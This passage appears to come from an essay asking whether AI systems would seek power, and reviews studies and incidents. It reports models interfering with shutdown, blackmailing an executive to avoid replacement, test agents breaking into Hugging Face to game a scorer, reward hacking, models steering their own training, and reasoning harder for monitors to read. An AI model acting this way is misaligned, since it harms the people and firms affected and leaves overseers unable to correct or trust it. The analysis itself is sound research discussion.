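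Competition between companies may act as a slower form of selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the usual conditions for evolution, because models differ, new ones inherit designs and data from older ones, and companies copy and deploy some much more than others. He expects competition among companies and armies to favour AI systems that gain influence and are hard to replace. Copies of one model may also cooperate with each other more readily than with people, as close relatives do.

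Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* disputes the comparison with natural selection. It argues that AI systems resemble domesticated animals, because people decide which ones to keep and choose cooperative ones. Unlike wolves, which had to survive by themselves, dogs had to suit their owners. But it also warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments, so the disagreement is partly about how much control people will keep.

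Domestication can produce harmful traits along with the ones owners select for. Breeders who wanted bulldogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A company that selects models for finishing difficult jobs may likewise get models that break rules to finish them, especially if customers see the result but not how the model achieved it.

Suppose 10 per cent of the AI systems in use have some overbearing trait, and their number grows by 20 per cent relative to the others with each new release because they finish more work. After ten releases, about 41 per cent of systems would have the trait. If customers notice and dislike it, and the number of these systems instead falls by 20 per cent relative to the others each time, their share would drop to about 1 per cent. Market selection can therefore spread the trait or make it rare, and Hendrycks's argument is more convincing where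 buyers cannot easily detect such traits.

### Whether AI lacks human restraints too

A man who would like to dominate his neighbours may also pity them, feel ashamed and fear their retaliation. Selection probably helped shape these feelings too. If Boehm is right that foragers punished bullies for 100,000 years, men who could restrain themselves had an advantage.

The reassuring argument that an AI system has no urge to dominate because it has no ancestors also implies that it has no inherited pity or shame. A landlord who wants only rent may still pity a dying tenant and refuse to evict her, but a system with the same modest goal and no pity would evict her. Pinker suggests that designers could instead build machines like the shmoos, cartoon creatures that happily cook themselves for people to eat. Perhaps they could, but the designers would have to create that disposition, because the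 absence of evolution does not provide it.

Human rulers also face limits unrelated to their feelings. They sleep, grow old and die, and they depend on soldiers who may refuse an order. Boehm's foragers could restrain a strong man because the rest of the group did not want him to rule them. An AI that directs thousands of copies of itself may face much less resistance from them, since they probably share its dispositions.

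However, if models can learn ambition and other human vices from text, they may also learn conscience and restraint from it. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests as well. Experiments are needed to determine how well these learned restraints hold when they conflict with a task.

### Experiments that change what a model stands to gain

When a model breaks a rule, several motives could explain it, just as several could explain a king's harem. Researchers can learn more about the motive by changing what breaking the rule achieves and seeing whether the model still breaks it, because observing the same conduct more often will not identify the motive.

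In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, which looked like a survival instinct. It still interfered in seven runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were prioritizing finishing the problems. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown mattered more, the models they tested, including o3, stopped interfering. A model that valued its own survival should have kept interfering. Palisade later reported that xAI's Grok 4 often interfered even with clearer instructions, so the explanation may not cover every model.

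Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is harder to interpret. Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive intended to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The models almost never tried blackmail if they faced neither replacement nor a conflict with their assigned goal. Some still tried it when the replacement model had the same goal, and an instrumental motive explains this less well.

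Imitation is a plausible explanation for these cases. The affair, the threat and the lack of other options resemble the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on fiction may continue the story in the expected way. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it treated the scenario as a game. But the researchers designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in actual use.

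### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pinker had written in 2018 that no program had made "a move toward taking over the lab". These models came closer to that, since they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

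OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that the researchers describe as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

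Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how the scorer worked. This fits the prediction that agents overstep when they cannot succeed legitimately.

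An AI system sorted the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents had written down during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computer systems or credentials | 66 |
| Explore and see what turned up | 44 |
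| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Restart the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

In a second analysis, about 60 per cent of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. None of these motives is a wish to command people or enjoy their deference. The 66 agents that sought access to systems and credentials fit Omohundro's argument best, because such access is useful for many purposes.

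One agent's behaviour is close to a natural experiment on motive. It organised hundreds of others, and during its active periods it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on their message board. It sent some agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. They found no connection, and the organiser then seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest, since Hugging Face's systems were still open to it.

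The agents also did not behave as if they had a strong survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. Zador and LeCun would predict this, but the volunteers often had little to lose. Several believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One hesitated until another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

The attack went ahead even though the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their permitted scope and some questioned whether taking part was ethical. One refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, because it thought the message would probably be unwanted or manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. In most cases, however, such doubts did not change what the agents did. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was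 impossible and its peers were already taking part. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so. These agents seem to have lacked the evolved urge, yet they still seriously misused their access. They also understood the rules, so this was not the kind of misunderstanding that Pinker had thought an intelligent machine would be too smart to make.

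This is the best available evidence on the motives of AI agents during a real attack, but it has serious limits. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the categories closely. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, which they found made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. An agent's written reasoning may also omit its actual motives. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which could explain much of the apparent loyalty to peers.

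### Tests of whether models keep to their limits

After the attack, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

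These are large improvements in conduct, if they carry over to real work. A model that scores zero may still fail occasionally, because 300 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 100. OpenAI also designed the test around an incident it already knew about, and other situations may prompt misconduct in other ways.

Models can also recognise tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its evaluations show about behaviour elsewhere. It also says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that in one test Sol nearly always reasoned about how it was being evaluated. The paper speculates that Astra may have read research on monitoring during training, which could affect what it writes where monitors can see. If so, researchers would have to be more careful about inferring motives from written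 reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning conduct that conflicts with what developers intend, as "low". In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the same rating for a newer Claude model, but described the company's risk ratings as ultimately a matter of "vibes". A low rating does not establish what a model's motives are, because it could also reflect limited abilities or effective safeguards.

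Gray Swan, an AI security company, compared models from several developers on reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task properly. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
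| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 per cent |

Reward hacking is not the same as seeking power, though the attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt at reward hacking. None of these models has an evolutionary past, yet one cheated nearly 80 times as often as another, so ancestry cannot explain the difference. The most likely cause is developers' choices in training. We can therefore predict little about how a model will behave from its lack of ancestors.

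### Models that break rules for good reasons

The most recent evidence on stated motives comes from *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 30 November 2026), which collected cases of models reasoning about their own training. The open model GLM-5.3 avoided a dishonest shortcut because it might "poison training data" and make future models worse. It also wrote that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, sometimes gave an answer it knew to be wrong because it expected to be rewarded for matching the answer key, and it tried to steer its training to preserve its values.

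Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that protecting one's values from change would be an instrumental aim, and here it appears alongside apparently good intentions. Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary is similarly dangerous because he believes things will go better if he is in charge. A model that is confident enough in its own values can resist correction without any desire to dominate.

These cases are more direct evidence of motive than a failure rate is, because they include the models' stated reasons. But they are a selection of striking examples, and the stated reasons may be no more reliable than a politician's account of why he ran for office. To test those reasons, researchers could convince a model that its values were not at risk and see whether it still tried to influence its training.

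### AI in the service of people who have the urge

An AI with no urge to abuse power could still carry out the wishes of a person who has that urge. Zador and LeCun expect people to use AI as a weapon, and they write that even in the worst case the robots would remain under our command. That is little reassurance to people whose own government could command the robots to act against them.

Pinker considered a villain who releases an army of destructive robots, and thought this unlikely because the villain would have to recruit skilled and loyal accomplices without anyone betraying him. Capable AI weakens this safeguard. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power by replacing the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help. In Summers's models, a ruler has to concede something to subordinates who can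 leave or fight, so he would have to concede much less if machines did their work.

An AI that refused such orders would restore some of the old limit. But refusal depends on training and can weaken from one model to the next. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in public use. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often.
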